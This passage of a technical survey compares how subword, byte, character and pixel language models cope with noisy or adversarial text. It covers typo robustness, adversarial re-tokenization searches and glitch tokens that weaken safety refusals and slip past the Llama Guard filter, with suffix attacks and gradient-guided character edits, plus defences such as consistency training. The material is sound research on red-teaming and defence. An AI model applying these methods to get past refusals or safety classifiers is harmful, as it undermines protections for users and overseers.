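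The meanChar model represents a word by the average of its letters' vectors, so "form" and "from" give it the same input and scrambling a word's letters has no effect. On German it scored 27.5 with or without scrambling, about seven points below charCNN's score on clean text. On keyboard typos it scored 3.3, roughly half of charCNN's 6.4. Discarding letter order therefore lowered accuracy on clean text and gave no protection against typos. On Czech, which has more complex word forms, meanChar scored only 3.7, against charCNN's 26.0 on clean text.

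Changing the training data helped far more, but only a little against kinds of noise the model hadn't seen. When Belinkov and Bisk trained charCNN on German text full of keyboard typos, its score on such typos rose from 6.4 to 33.3, close to its original score on clean text. Its score on real misspellings stayed at about 14. Training on fully scrambled words raised the score on swapped letters to 33.4 but lowered the score on keyboard typos to 3.0. Training on a mixture of scrambling, typos and real misspellings brought the score on every kind of noise to about 30, but lowered the score on clean text by 3.5 points. The result for real misspellings may be inflated, since the errors in the training and test texts came from the same list.

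### A byte model trained from scratch

Later byte-level models did better. Pagnoni and colleagues trained their Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) and a subword model that used Llama 3's tokenizer on the same data, with 8 billion parameters each and the same computing budget. They then added noise to HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the right ending for a short passage from four options, so guessing gives 25%. The five kinds of noise were capitals with a space after every letter, random deletion of 10% of characters, random capitals, repetition of 20% of characters up to four times, and all capitals.

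BLT did better than the subword model on all five kinds of noise. Its lead was largest on letter-spaced text (57.9% against 45.6%) and smallest on dropped characters and plain capitals, at 4.4 points each. Averaged over the five, BLT scored 65.1% and the subword model 56.9%. (The paper's table prints 64.3% for BLT, which doesn't match its five rows.) The two were only 1.5 points apart on clean text, so overall model quality alone doesn't explain BLT's lead on noisy text. The comparison slightly favours BLT, because Pagnoni and colleagues lowered its patching threshold at test time, which gives the main network more steps.

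Llama 3.1, a subword model of the same size trained on sixteen times as much text, averaged 64.3% on the noisy versions and beat BLT on letter-spaced text, with 61.3%. More data, and perhaps a wider range of odd spelling in it, closed about nine-tenths of the gap without changing the encoder.

Extra training data did not help in the same way on spelling tasks. BLT spelled words out correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the subword model trained on the same data. Llama 3.1, which was trained on more data, scored lower than that subword model on the spelling benchmark as a whole. Although BLT could spell words almost perfectly, it still had trouble understanding text with missing letters, losing 22 points on HellaSwag when one character in ten was removed.

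### Byte models converted from subword models

Each network in the BLT comparison learned from scratch, so the encoder could affect everything the network learned. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (Bao, Leng and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two trained subword models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen-3 4B. It gives each one a new byte-reading front end based on H-Net, which uses a learned router to decide where to cut the text. The modified model (the "student") is then trained to imitate the original (the "teacher"). After the first stage of training, the student reads bytes but still outputs tokens, so the main change is on the input side.

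This change alone brought no gain. Bao and colleagues used the same five kinds of noise and a measure taken from the original H-Net paper,

robustness score = 100 × (noisy accuracy − 25) / (clean accuracy − 25),

which is the percentage of above-chance accuracy that survives the noise. The Llama teacher scored 59.7 and its student 59.1. For Qwen the scores were 68.3 and 65.8. After a second stage, in which the students learned to write bytes as well, their scores fell to 55.4 and 53.4.

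The router may be part of the reason. Bao and colleagues trained it to copy the teacher's token boundaries, and it learned to cut just before every space. Letter-spaced text has a space after every letter, so the router cut it into single letters, much as a tokenizer would. When they penalised cuts at spaces, noise lowered the student's accuracy by an average of 14.5 points instead of 19.6. However, its clean accuracy also fell, from 72.9% to 58.5%, and its accuracy was lower than before on every kind of noise. The smaller drop may only mean that the student had less accuracy to lose.

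Bao and colleagues then trained the Llama teacher and its student for ten rounds on noisy HellaSwag questions. On letter-spaced text the subword model did not improve (46.62% before, 46.59% after), while the byte model rose from 48.8% to 56.1%. They attribute the subword model's result to a "hard bottleneck" imposed by the fixed vocabulary. That explanation is doubtful, because other subword models do well on the same kind of text. Qwen-3 4B scored 59.9% without any training on noise, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.3% in the BLT tests. A fixed vocabulary evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning to read spaced-out letters, although this model did not learn it from this training.

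The two models were close on the other kinds of noise. After training, the subword model led on dropped characters (59.3% to 58.3%), repeated characters (58.6% to 56.4%) and random capitals (57.6% to 56.4%), while the byte model led on plain capitals. Without the letter-spaced test, the subword model's average would be 59.9% and the byte model's 59.7%.

The table compares the HellaSwag results, with robustness scores for the 8B models calculated from their published accuracies. Small differences between the two papers' results may be due to different test setups.

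| Model | Reads | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 tokenizer, 8B | subwords | 79.1 | 56.9 | 59.0 |
| BLT, 8B, same data | bytes | 80.6 | 65.1 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, 16 times the data | subwords | 80.7 | 64.3 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | subwords | 73.8 | 54.1 | 59.7 |
| Its byte student | bytes | 72.9 | 53.3 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B, trained on noise | subwords | 71.9 | 57.2 | 68.7 |
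| Its byte student, trained on noise | bytes | 73.6 | 59.0 | 69.9 |
| Qwen-3, 4B | subwords | 73.6 | 58.2 | 68.3 |
| Its byte student | bytes | 72.5 | 56.3 | 65.8 |

Training from scratch on bytes raised the score by 13 points. Training a subword model on sixteen times as much data raised it by nearly 12, and ten rounds of training on noise raised it by 9. Model size is not the main factor, since Qwen-3 4B did better than the 8B model with Llama 3's tokenizer. Training on bytes seems to make robustness easier to learn from a given amount of text, but switching a subword-trained network to byte input is not enough alone to make it robust. Other methods, such as showing a subword model random splits of its training text, may give the same benefit.

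### Lookalike letters

Pixel models have a much clearer advantage when the noise replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. An attacker can replace every letter in some words, such as "peace". Its code points (the numbers that identify characters) are 112 101 97 99 101 in Latin letters and 1088 1077 1072 1089 1077 in Cyrillic lookalikes. None of the original bytes or subwords survives, but the picture is the same if the font draws these letters the same way in both alphabets. Some other lookalikes differ by a small mark or a slightly different curve, which changes only a few pixels.

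Rust and colleagues compared their pixel model, PIXEL, with BERT, a subword model trained on the same English text. They replaced characters with lookalikes from a standard list and had the models label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. PIXEL's accuracy stayed above 92% while BERT's fell to 38%, even though the further training for this task (fine-tuning) had included the noise for both models. The results come from single runs, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

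BERT is an unusually weak baseline here. Its tokenizer replaces text it cannot encode with a single "unknown" token, so many different words can become identical inputs, and fine-tuning cannot recover the lost letters. A model that uses a byte-level tokenizer or reads bytes directly would keep the characters distinct and could learn what they stand for. None of the five kinds of noise in the HellaSwag tests includes lookalike characters, so those results don't show how much of PIXEL's advantage would remain against BLT.

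In *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) built a pixel model that can also write text. It draws each token as a separate small picture and predicts the next token in the usual way. They compared it with an ordinary text model of similar size on passages where randomly chosen characters were replaced with substitutes from a list. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. With half the characters replaced, the text model's perplexity rose from 269 to 79,457 and the pixel model's from 139 to 485.

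These figures overstate the difference. Yang and colleagues assumed that the noisy sentence splits into the same tokens as the clean one, though they acknowledge that noise usually changes the split. The pixel model therefore received images already divided at the correct token boundaries. If it also had to predict the clean tokens while the text model had to predict the corrupted ones, as the description suggests, the two perplexities measure different tasks. Both models were also very small and were trained for five hours on one graphics card. On a separate test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the pixel model lost about half as much accuracy as the text model, a much smaller advantage.

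*MIXAR* (Hu, Tai and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these models, reads and writes pixels in eight languages and has up to 477 million parameters. Hu and colleagues report that it withstands orthographic attacks "more gracefully than tokenizer-based models". They also trained a subword model on the same multilingual text, so the two encoders can be compared without a difference in data. Size greatly affected MIXAR's accuracy on clean text. On a topic classification test in the languages seen in training, a 116-million-parameter MIXAR scored 67.1, the subword model scored 77.8, and the 477-million-parameter MIXAR scored 78.5.

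### Where pixels help less

Ordinary misspellings change how a word looks as well as its code points. In the word-labelling test, Rust and colleagues also tried keyboard typos, shuffled letters, missing vowels and phonetic spellings, among others. These did little harm to either model, so the pixel model had little room to do better. Part of the reason is probably that the task is easy, since neighbouring words often show whether a damaged word is a noun or a verb.

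On the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, noise hurt both models. PIXEL lost less accuracy than BERT under most kinds of noise, though the difference varied from one kind to the next. But PIXEL scores lower on clean English, so under light noise it can still give more wrong answers than BERT. It averaged 74.1 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, against BERT's 80.0, and scored 78.1% against 84.0% on a similar sentence-pair test in that collection.

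Adding or removing a letter also causes a problem for PIXEL that replacing a letter with a lookalike mostly avoids. PIXEL cuts its strip of text into squares at fixed intervals, so an added letter pushes everything after it to the right and changes how the later words are divided among the squares. In the word-labelling test, Rust and colleagues started every word in a new square, which would have kept this damage within the word, but running text isn't laid out that way.

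Fonts are another weakness of pixel models, but not of text models, which never receive the font. Rust and colleagues fine-tuned PIXEL to judge whether reviews were positive, using the same font for fine-tuning and testing so that it had a chance to adapt. It scored 89.6% with the font from its pretraining, 84.2% with a similar serif font and 72.9% with a font that draws a small picture for each letter. Someone who can only type text can't change the font, because the system's operator chooses it. MIXAR's renderer includes a fixed set of fonts, so the same text produces identical pixels on every machine.

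### Code prompts and the worst of five

The results so far are averages over corrupted texts. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure on programming problems in *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*. They rewrote each problem using four families of meaning-preserving changes: renaming functions, changing the formatting, rewriting the syntax and paraphrasing the description. For each type of change, they made five random variants and counted the problem as solved only if the model got all five right.

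The four models each had 7 billion parameters and were trained on the same number of input symbols. A token covers 3.7 bytes on average, so the byte-only model was trained on about a quarter as much code as the tokenizer model. The two "proxy" models received 90% of their training samples in compressed form and 10% as raw bytes, but only bytes at test time. One proxy model used an ordinary tokenizer as its compressor, and the other used a small neural network.

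| Model | Reads when tested | Solved, original prompts (%) | Solved on all five variants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | tokens | 32.9 | 14.9 |
| Bytes only | bytes | 26.2 | 18.7 |
| Proxy, tokenizer | bytes | 32.9 | 19.1 |
| Proxy, neural | bytes | 30.5 | 19.8 |

The tokenizer model and the tokenizer-proxy model solved the same share of the original problems, so the proxy model's 4.2-point lead does not come from being better at programming. Formatting changes account for most of the gap. When whitespace and indentation changed, the models that read bytes stayed close to their original scores, while the tokenizer model's score fell sharply. Syntax rewrites hurt all four models badly. These results are good evidence that reading bytes helps with whitespace changes in code, but we can infer little from them about misspelled words.

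The neural compressor often gives the same code to passages that differ only in spaces or line breaks, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that this may have taught the model to ignore such details. But the compressor is not used at test time, and the model receives every space as a byte. Its tolerance of formatting is therefore learned rather than guaranteed by the design, and could fail on an unusual input.

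Counting only the worst of five variants comes closer to measuring an attack, but the variants are few and random. Suppose two models each answer 95% of noisy inputs correctly. One always fails on the same 5% of questions, whatever the noise, and the other has an independent 5% chance of failing on each variant of any question. Their average accuracy is the same, but if an attacker can try a hundred variants of each question, the first model still answers 95% of questions correctly under every variant, and the second fewer than 1%. With five variants, the scores would be 95% and 77%. An attacker who uses gradients to guide the edits may need far fewer tries.

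An attacker can also use changes that the test leaves out, such as invisible characters. These benchmarks measure translation, comprehension, word labelling and programming. They include no requests that a model should refuse, so a good score is no evidence of whether a model would refuse one.

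## Attacks that re-split the same text, and training against them

A safety-trained model can refuse a request but comply when exactly the same text is split into different tokens. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) demonstrated this on three small open models. Because the text is identical, neither its meaning nor its spelling can explain the difference, so re-splitting is an unusually clean test of how much safety depends on the input representation.

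### Searching for a harmful split

Let N(i) be the number of ways to split the first i symbols of a text. Every split ends in some token, so

N(i) = Σ N(i − |t|), with N(0) = 1,

where the sum runs over the vocabulary entries t that match the text ending at position i. For "lower·" and the toy vocabulary this gives nine. With a real vocabulary the number grows exponentially with the length of the text. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", for example, but its vocabulary also allows "peng" and "uin".

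A whole request has too many splits to try them all, so Geh and colleagues search step by step. They define the distance from one split to another as the number of tokens that have to be inserted, with deletions free. A split's neighbours are the splits at distance two. In the toy vocabulary, the canonical "low, er·" has two neighbours, "lo, w, er·" and "low, e, r·". In a longer text, a step can also shift the boundary between two adjacent tokens or merge tokens in two places. The number of neighbours grows at most with the square of the number of tokens, and Geh and colleagues prove that a chain of neighbours links any split to any other.

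The attacker first picks a target, such as the opening words of a compliant answer. The search computes how likely the model is to produce that target after each neighbouring split, moves to the one that makes it most likely, and repeats. To save time, Geh and colleagues scored 128 randomly chosen neighbours at each step.

The attack is useful only if the model can still interpret the request. On a 15-question quiz, accuracy fell gradually as the splits moved away from the canonical one, so re-splitting could weaken refusal while leaving the request intelligible to the model.

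Some token boundaries matter much more than others. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) split one token at a time at 526 positions in twenty sentences and measured how well OLMo 2 7B predicted the words that followed. The median split made the continuation about 10% less likely, and 39% of splits made it more likely. But splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in one sentence made the continuation 56 times less likely. An attacker can search for such sensitive points, while random splitting hits them only by chance.

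The table shows results on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the model complies with a relevant answer. GCG uses gradients to build a suffix for the request, and AutoDAN evolves text that goes before and after it.

| Attack | Llama 3, 1B | Gemma 2, 2B | OLMo 2, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (canonical split) | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Re-splitting | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.214 |
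| GCG | 0.073 | 0.170 | 0.044 |
| AutoDAN | 0.060 | 0.429 | 0.239 |
| AutoDAN with re-splitting | 0.099 | 0.390 | 0.670 |

Re-splitting was the strongest single attack on Llama 3 but not on the other two models. On OLMo 2 it combined well with AutoDAN, even though Geh and colleagues reused the splits they had found for the bare request. Wolf and colleagues later saw a more extreme case on the same model, where putting the start of a compliant answer into the user's message never worked by itself but worked on 86% of requests when they added a re-splitting search.

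Separate safety filters have the same weakness if they share the model's tokenizer. Llama Guard, a classifier that flags unsafe prompts, missed 3.3% of the AdvBench requests in their canonical form and 16.2% after re-splitting. The search had targeted only the chat model, so a search that also targeted the filter might get more requests past it.

### Who can choose the split

This attack requires submitting token IDs directly, since typed text always gets the canonical split. The search also requires the model's output probabilities, but an attacker can try random splits instead. Wolf and colleagues found that random splits that added 21 to 40 tokens drew an unsafe answer from OLMo 2 7B on 22.8% of attempts, so an attacker who sees only the answers could keep trying.

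A service that accepts token numbers can decode them to text and tokenize the text again. Geh and colleagues point out that this loses no information only if every token has its own string, which is often not the case. Gemma 2, for example, has two tokens for the letter "q". The duplicates hardly matter for security, since the attacker still gets only one split per text.

The attack is then open only to people who hold the weights, and they could retrain the model to stop refusing anyway. The practical threat is therefore narrow, and the result matters more for what it shows about safety training. Pretraining teaches a model to read word fragments in many contexts, while the much smaller safety stage teaches it to refuse requests split in the canonical way. This is a case of mismatched generalization. Geh and colleagues conclude that a full fix may require building safety into pretraining.

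### Byte models and patch boundaries

If the vocabulary contains only single bytes, exactly one entry matches at each position. The recurrence becomes N(i) = N(i − 1), so every text has only one split. Plain byte input therefore makes re-splitting attacks impossible. Byte-level BPE still allows them because its vocabulary also contains merged tokens.

When a model groups bytes into patches, its output depends on both the bytes and where the patches start. Normally a fixed procedure computes the patch starts from the bytes, so each text still has only one layout. But someone running the model can override the procedure, and changing the layout can greatly affect the output.

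Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute*, varied where a one-billion-parameter BLT model started patches in worked solutions to school maths problems. With its default layout, which starts a patch at about a quarter of the bytes, the model correctly predicted 76.8% of the computed results. When the entropy rule could start patches at only about a tenth of the bytes, accuracy fell to 19.0%. Placing one of those starts after every equals sign raised it to 51.8%. Both sparse layouts used the same bytes, weights and number of patches. The model was not trained on layouts this sparse, which probably exaggerates the effect.

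Patching therefore brings back something like re-splitting for an attacker with this level of access. An attacker who types text has to edit the bytes to move a boundary, but small edits can be enough. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *When the next byte's type is fixed*, traces the failures to the character before each number. After an equals sign, the next byte is almost certainly a digit, so its entropy can hardly exceed log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which is just below the sparse layout's threshold of about 3.36. Replacing "=" with "is" makes the next byte less predictable, and it raised the share of numbers that began a new patch from 18.9% to 65.7%. When patches began at a quarter of the bytes, 97% of the numbers already began one, so the same edit would change little.

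Neither of these papers searched for damaging layouts or measured refusals. They leave open whether an attacker could weaken a byte model's refusals by moving its patch boundaries, and whether a learned router such as H-Net's would be easier to manipulate than an entropy rule. A good test would compare two sets of edits to harmful requests that are the same size and affect the meaning equally, but only one of which moves the boundaries. Without that comparison, a successful edit might have worked only because it changed the letters.

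### Training on random splits

Developers who want to keep their tokenizer can train the model on many splits of each text. Steger, Li and colleagues tested this in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), using a one-billion-parameter Llama model that they fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions about the letters in words. After fine-tuning on canonical splits, the model scored 94.0% on canonical questions and 64.2% on randomly split ones. A search for the worst split, adapted from Geh and colleagues' method, reduced the score to 6.1%, a drop about three times as large as the one from random splits.

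The way random splits are drawn in training affects robustness to attack. An earlier method, StochasTok, picks a token, cuts it into two vocabulary entries, and repeats. It can't produce "re, vol, ution" from "revolution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary, and it favours some splits over others. Steger and colleagues' alternative, Uniform-K, draws with equal probability from all splits of the whole input at a chosen distance. With a moderate amount of splitting in training, the two methods lost almost the same accuracy on random test splits (0.5 and 0.6 points), but Uniform-K did better under attack, keeping 69.6% accuracy.

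Training on random splits lowered accuracy on canonical questions by at most 1.2 points, and most of the settings that Steger and colleagues tried raised it slightly. But questions about letters are an unusual task, since splitting exposes the letters, and the experiment provides no direct evidence about refusals.

### Making the model answer every split alike

Wolf and colleagues did test refusals, and first asked which part of the training text to re-split. Suppose a training run splits at random the text that the model has to predict. The model must then guess the split as well as the words, and the split is pure chance. Their first proposition states that the lowest achievable loss rises by exactly the entropy of the splitting rule:

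lowest loss = uncertainty about the text + uncertainty about how the rule splits it.

If the rule chose evenly among the nine splits of "lower·", encoding that one word would take an extra log₂ 9 (about 3.2) bits. A model trained this way also learns to write non-canonical splits itself. In one run with heavy splitting, 42% of the tokens it wrote were non-canonical.

The second proposition covers randomly splitting the prompt while keeping the answer's canonical split. The splitting rule depends only on the prompt, so the chosen split carries no extra information about the answer, and the lowest achievable loss is the same as in ordinary training. An ideal model would ignore the split. Ordinary training doesn't teach this because it constrains the model's behaviour on only one split of each prompt. A real training run with random splits may still do worse than ordinary training, since the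 result concerns only the optimum.

Their method, consistency training, follows from the second proposition. A frozen copy of the model receives the prompt in its canonical split, while the copy being trained receives eight random splits of it. Training penalises any difference between the two. The method needs no labels or written refusals, because the frozen copy already refuses harmful requests in canonical form. Wolf and colleagues compared three measures of the difference, based on the predicted next tokens along an answer, the internal vectors at the last position of the prompt, or the internal vectors both at that position and along the answer.

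The table shows the share of 200 held-out harmful requests that OLMo 2 7B answered unsafely, as judged by Llama Guard. Wolf and colleagues ran a new search against each trained model, which is a much harder test than replaying old attacks.

| Training | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.400 |
| Canonical prompts only | 0.325 |
| Deep random splits, harmless prompts only | 0.315 |
| StochasTok, light splits of prompts and answers | 0.205 |
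| Light splits of prompts, matching outputs | 0.165 |
| Deep splits, matching outputs | 0.020 |
| Deep splits, matching vectors at the end of the prompt | 0.038 |

The last two figures are averages over three runs, and they vary more between runs than between methods. In a small hand-labelled sample, about three in ten of the answers the judge marked unsafe were not harmful compliance. A second judge gave lower rates throughout, but every trained model still did better than the untrained one.

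The training needed deep splits, with 3.6 times as many tokens as the canonical split rather than 1.3 times, and prompts that included harmful requests. More splits of each prompt did not make up for fewer prompts. In a separate test on Llama 3.2 3B, Wolf and colleagues matched outputs on an eighth of the prompts, with eight times as many splits of each. Attack success on sampled answers was 0.206, compared with 0.022 for the full set of prompts.

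### What the attack does inside the model

To see why refusals fail, Wolf and colleagues trained two probes, linear classifiers applied to the model's internal vector at the end of the prompt. One separates harmful from harmless requests, and the other identifies the topic. They fitted both only once, on the untrained model with canonical splits.

| Harmful requests to the untrained model | Refusal probe accuracy | Topic probe accuracy |
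|---|---|---|
| Canonical split | 1.000 | 0.762 |
| Random splits, as deep as the attack's | 0.603 | 0.571 |
| Splits found by the attack | 0.317 | 0.587 |

Random splitting damages both the refusal signal and the topic signal. The search then removes much more of the refusal signal but no more of the topic signal, so the model still represents the topic fairly well but no longer represents the request as something to refuse. When Wolf and colleagues added the usual "refusal direction" back to the model's vectors, it refused 79% of the attacked requests that had previously succeeded. A random direction of the same size had no such effect. The model could evidently still refuse, but the attacked text didn't trigger refusal.

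After consistency training on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the same refusal probe scored between 0.79 and 0.98 under attack. After training on harmless prompts alone, it scored 0.333, even though that training had removed about three quarters of the distance between the final-layer vectors of re-split harmful prompts and those of their canonical versions. Making the vectors more similar overall was not enough to protect the direction that refusal depends on.

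Training on mixed prompts also helped against misspellings, which it had never included. Typos and unusual splits both break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, so a model may handle them similarly. Eight random letter substitutions per request raised the untrained model's rate of unsafe answers from zero to 19.5%, while the rate in the models trained on mixed prompts stayed at or below 1%. After training on harmless prompts only, the rate was 26.5%, higher than before training.

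### Whether the vulnerability moved

Wolf and colleagues then attacked the same models with BEAST, which appends a 40-token suffix found by a guided search. The next table shows both success rates and the change in benchmark accuracy, in percentage points. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school maths, and IFEval tests the ability to follow precise instructions. The OLMo figures come from a separate set of searches and differ slightly from those above.

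| Model and what training matched | Re-splitting | Suffix | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 0.320 | 0.410 | – | – | – |
| Outputs | 0.005 | 0.225 | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Vectors, end of prompt | 0.015 | 0.170 | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| Vectors, end of prompt and answer | 0.005 | 0.295 | −0.5 | −2.4 | −13.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, untrained | 0.385 | 0.465 | – | – | – |
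| Outputs | 0.095 | 0.735 | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| Vectors, end of prompt | 0.040 | 0.245 | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |
| Vectors, end of prompt and answer | 0.095 | 0.760 | −1.1 | −7.7 | −13.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B, untrained | 0.400 | 0.655 | – | – | – |
| Outputs | 0.028 | 0.816 | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Vectors, end of prompt | 0.032 | 0.455 | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| Vectors, end of prompt and answer | 0.040 | 0.745 | −1.2 | −4.5 | −10.5 |

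On Gemma and OLMo, two of the three methods nearly eliminated re-splitting attacks but made suffix attacks more successful. The suffix search had the same budget before and after training, so working suffixes became easier to find. This goes further than moving a vulnerability, because training against one attack strengthened another. It is also a poor trade for a developer whose users can only submit text, because those users could never choose the split but can usually send a suffix if they find one that works.

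It is unclear whether random splitting is the cause, because fine-tuning of any kind can erode refusals and the suffix comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on canonical prompts alone. On Llama 3.2, all three methods lowered both success rates, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

Matching the vectors at the end of the prompt lowered both rates on all three models, but much of Gemma's apparent resistance to suffixes came from having lost the ability to answer. Under the suffix attack, 41% of its answers were degenerate, such as one token repeated over and over. Wolf and colleagues count these as failed attacks, which is reasonable because they contain nothing harmful. If they had kept the judge's verdicts, the suffix attack's success rate would be 0.640, above the untrained model's 0.465. About 42% of the coherent answers were unsafe, hardly better than before training. The model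 also lost 54 points on school maths.

The OLMo result is the most convincing. The success rate of re-splitting fell from 0.400 to 0.032 and that of suffixes from 0.655 to 0.455, with a loss of 4 to 12 points on the benchmarks. Suffixes still worked almost half the time. The method that did best against suffixes slightly lowered the success rate of searched character edits on OLMo but raised it on Gemma.

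### Glitch tokens

A second weakness of a fixed vocabulary is that it can contain tokens the model never learned to use. Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often on different text, so a string can be common enough in the tokenizer's text to get its own token but almost absent from the model's training text. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. Anyone can trigger the weakness by typing such a string, because the canonical split produces the badly learned token. The model may then respond with nonsense or something unrelated.

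*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) shows how to find these tokens from a model's weights. In many models, training updates a token's input vector only when the token appears in the text, so the vector of an unused token stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero. Other models use one table of vectors for both input and output, and the vectors of their unused tokens end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo ranked tokens by these signs and asked the model to repeat the most suspicious 2%. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it less than a 1% chance of appearing where it should.

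Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, and Llama 3 8B had 556. The differences between models support the explanation. GPT-J, which used GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on other data, had 200, while the largest GPT-2 had 67. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, had 10.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) repairs glitch tokens by re-splitting them. Deleting the merge rule that creates a glitch token fixes some failures but causes others, because longer words may be built from that token. In Qwen3.8 27B, blocking "rastructure" also broke "Infrastructure". *GlitchPatch* instead leaves the tokenizer unchanged. For each glitch token, it searches in advance for a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same bytes and that the model handles well, then substitutes that sequence whenever the glitch token appears in a prompt.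 Across ten models, this fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens and, by design, left all other tokens untouched. In the paper's comparison, the best rival method, which adds a small trained component to the model, fixed 70.7%.

Their definition of a glitch token is much broader than Land and Bartolo's. A token counts if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and 12% to 20% of a vocabulary meets that definition. Many of these tokens are probably well trained, since subword models often can't spell tokens they understand.

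Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model and got unsafe answers to 23.4% of them without GlitchPatch and 6.1% with it. The text was identical in both conditions, so the difference must come from how the tokenizer encoded it. Here a non-canonical split restored refusals instead of weakening them. The operator fixes the replacements in advance, so the attacker still has only one split per text.

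A byte model has no rare merged tokens, so it avoids almost all of this. UTF-8 text uses only 243 of the 256 byte values, and Land and Bartolo found that tokens for unused values were a common source of untrained entries in subword vocabularies. A byte model with all 256 values could have the same 13 untrained entries, but an attacker could reach them only through an interface that accepts invalid UTF-8.

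## Searched character edits against subword, character and byte models

An attacker who can only type text can still change its letters. Researchers first found an efficient way to search for the most damaging changes in work on character-level models.

### Estimating the best letter swap

A character-level model can take in each letter as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that letter's place and 0 everywhere else. Swapping letter a for letter b at position i turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimate the effect on the model's loss J from two gradient values:

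change in J ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a),

where xᵢ(b) is the entry for letter b at position i. Running the model forwards and backwards once gives these values for every letter at every position, so the attacker can rank all the possible swaps without trying each one.

Suppose a classifier reads the word "sun", its alphabet has only four letters, and the gradient values are as follows.

| Position | s | u | n | o |
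|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (now "s") | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 (now "u") | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 (now "n") | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Changing "u" to "o" gains the most, 0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.7. An "s" in third place has the largest value, 0.5, but that swap gains only 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Changing "u" to "o" produces "son", a real word with a different meaning, and HotFlip rejects edits that produce known words. The attacker would therefore take the next best swap, "u" to "n", which gains 0.5 and produces "snn".

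HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of swaps, because inserting a letter pushes the rest of the word one place to the right. It treats deletions the same way. It combines several edits using a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising versions of the text at each step and recomputes the gradient for each.

### Character-level classifiers and translators

The target was a character-level classifier that sorted news stories into four topics. The search fooled it on 98.16% of stories even when limited to swaps. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label of a story about the Soweto township's centenary from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). Crowd workers sorted the edited stories almost as accurately as the originals (85.71% against 87.49%), so the edits rarely hid the topic from people.

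Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that reading characters contributed to the model's vulnerability. A word-level model gives every unknown word the same "unknown" vector, whereas a character-level model computes a new vector for each misspelling, and that vector can land near an unrelated word. For example, one edit changed "local" to "loral", whose nearest neighbours included "moral" and "coral". They did not run the same attack on a word-level model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

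Training on random typos barely helped, and HotFlip's search still succeeded 95.63% of the time. Training on HotFlip's edits lowered that rate to 69.32% and slightly improved accuracy on clean text.

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, compared searched edits with random ones more closely. Searching added little when the attacker only wanted a bad translation and could edit every word. Swapping neighbouring letters in German text reduced the BLEU score to 4.9 with a search and 4.7 without one. Searching helped much more when the attacker wanted to remove one particular word from the translation. Successful attacks on German took an average of 1.9 character edits with a search and 6.5 with random edits, and the search used about a quarter as many queries. The gradient formula predicted damage only roughly, with a rank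 correlation of 0.61 between estimated and actual damage.

The next table shows how training affected the German-to-English scores.

| Training text | Clean text | Scrambled words | Searched edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 31.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Belinkov and Bisk's mixture of noise | 29.2 | 28.9 | 6.1 |
| Clean and searched edits | 31.8 | 7.8 | 26.5 |
| Clean, searched edits and noise | 31.5 | 29.0 | 25.1 |

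The model trained on noise handled scrambled words well but was almost as easy to attack as the model trained on clean text. Its score under attack slightly understates its robustness, because the attack started from text that was already noisy. But the model scored between 28 and 30 on each kind of noise it had trained on, so the searched edits must account for most of the drop to 6.1.

### Charmer and defences against typos

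HotFlip's formula does not apply directly to subword models, because editing one letter can replace several tokens and change how many there are. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) instead computes the vectors for every one-letter variant of a sentence and uses the gradient to pick the variant likely to do the most damage. Many of these variants lie far from the original in the model's vector space, where a gradient estimate is less reliable. An attacker can also plan edits as subwords and then submit ordinary text. In *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022), the tokenizer's split differed from the planned split for 31.2% of the edited words, but this caused only 3% of attacks to fail.

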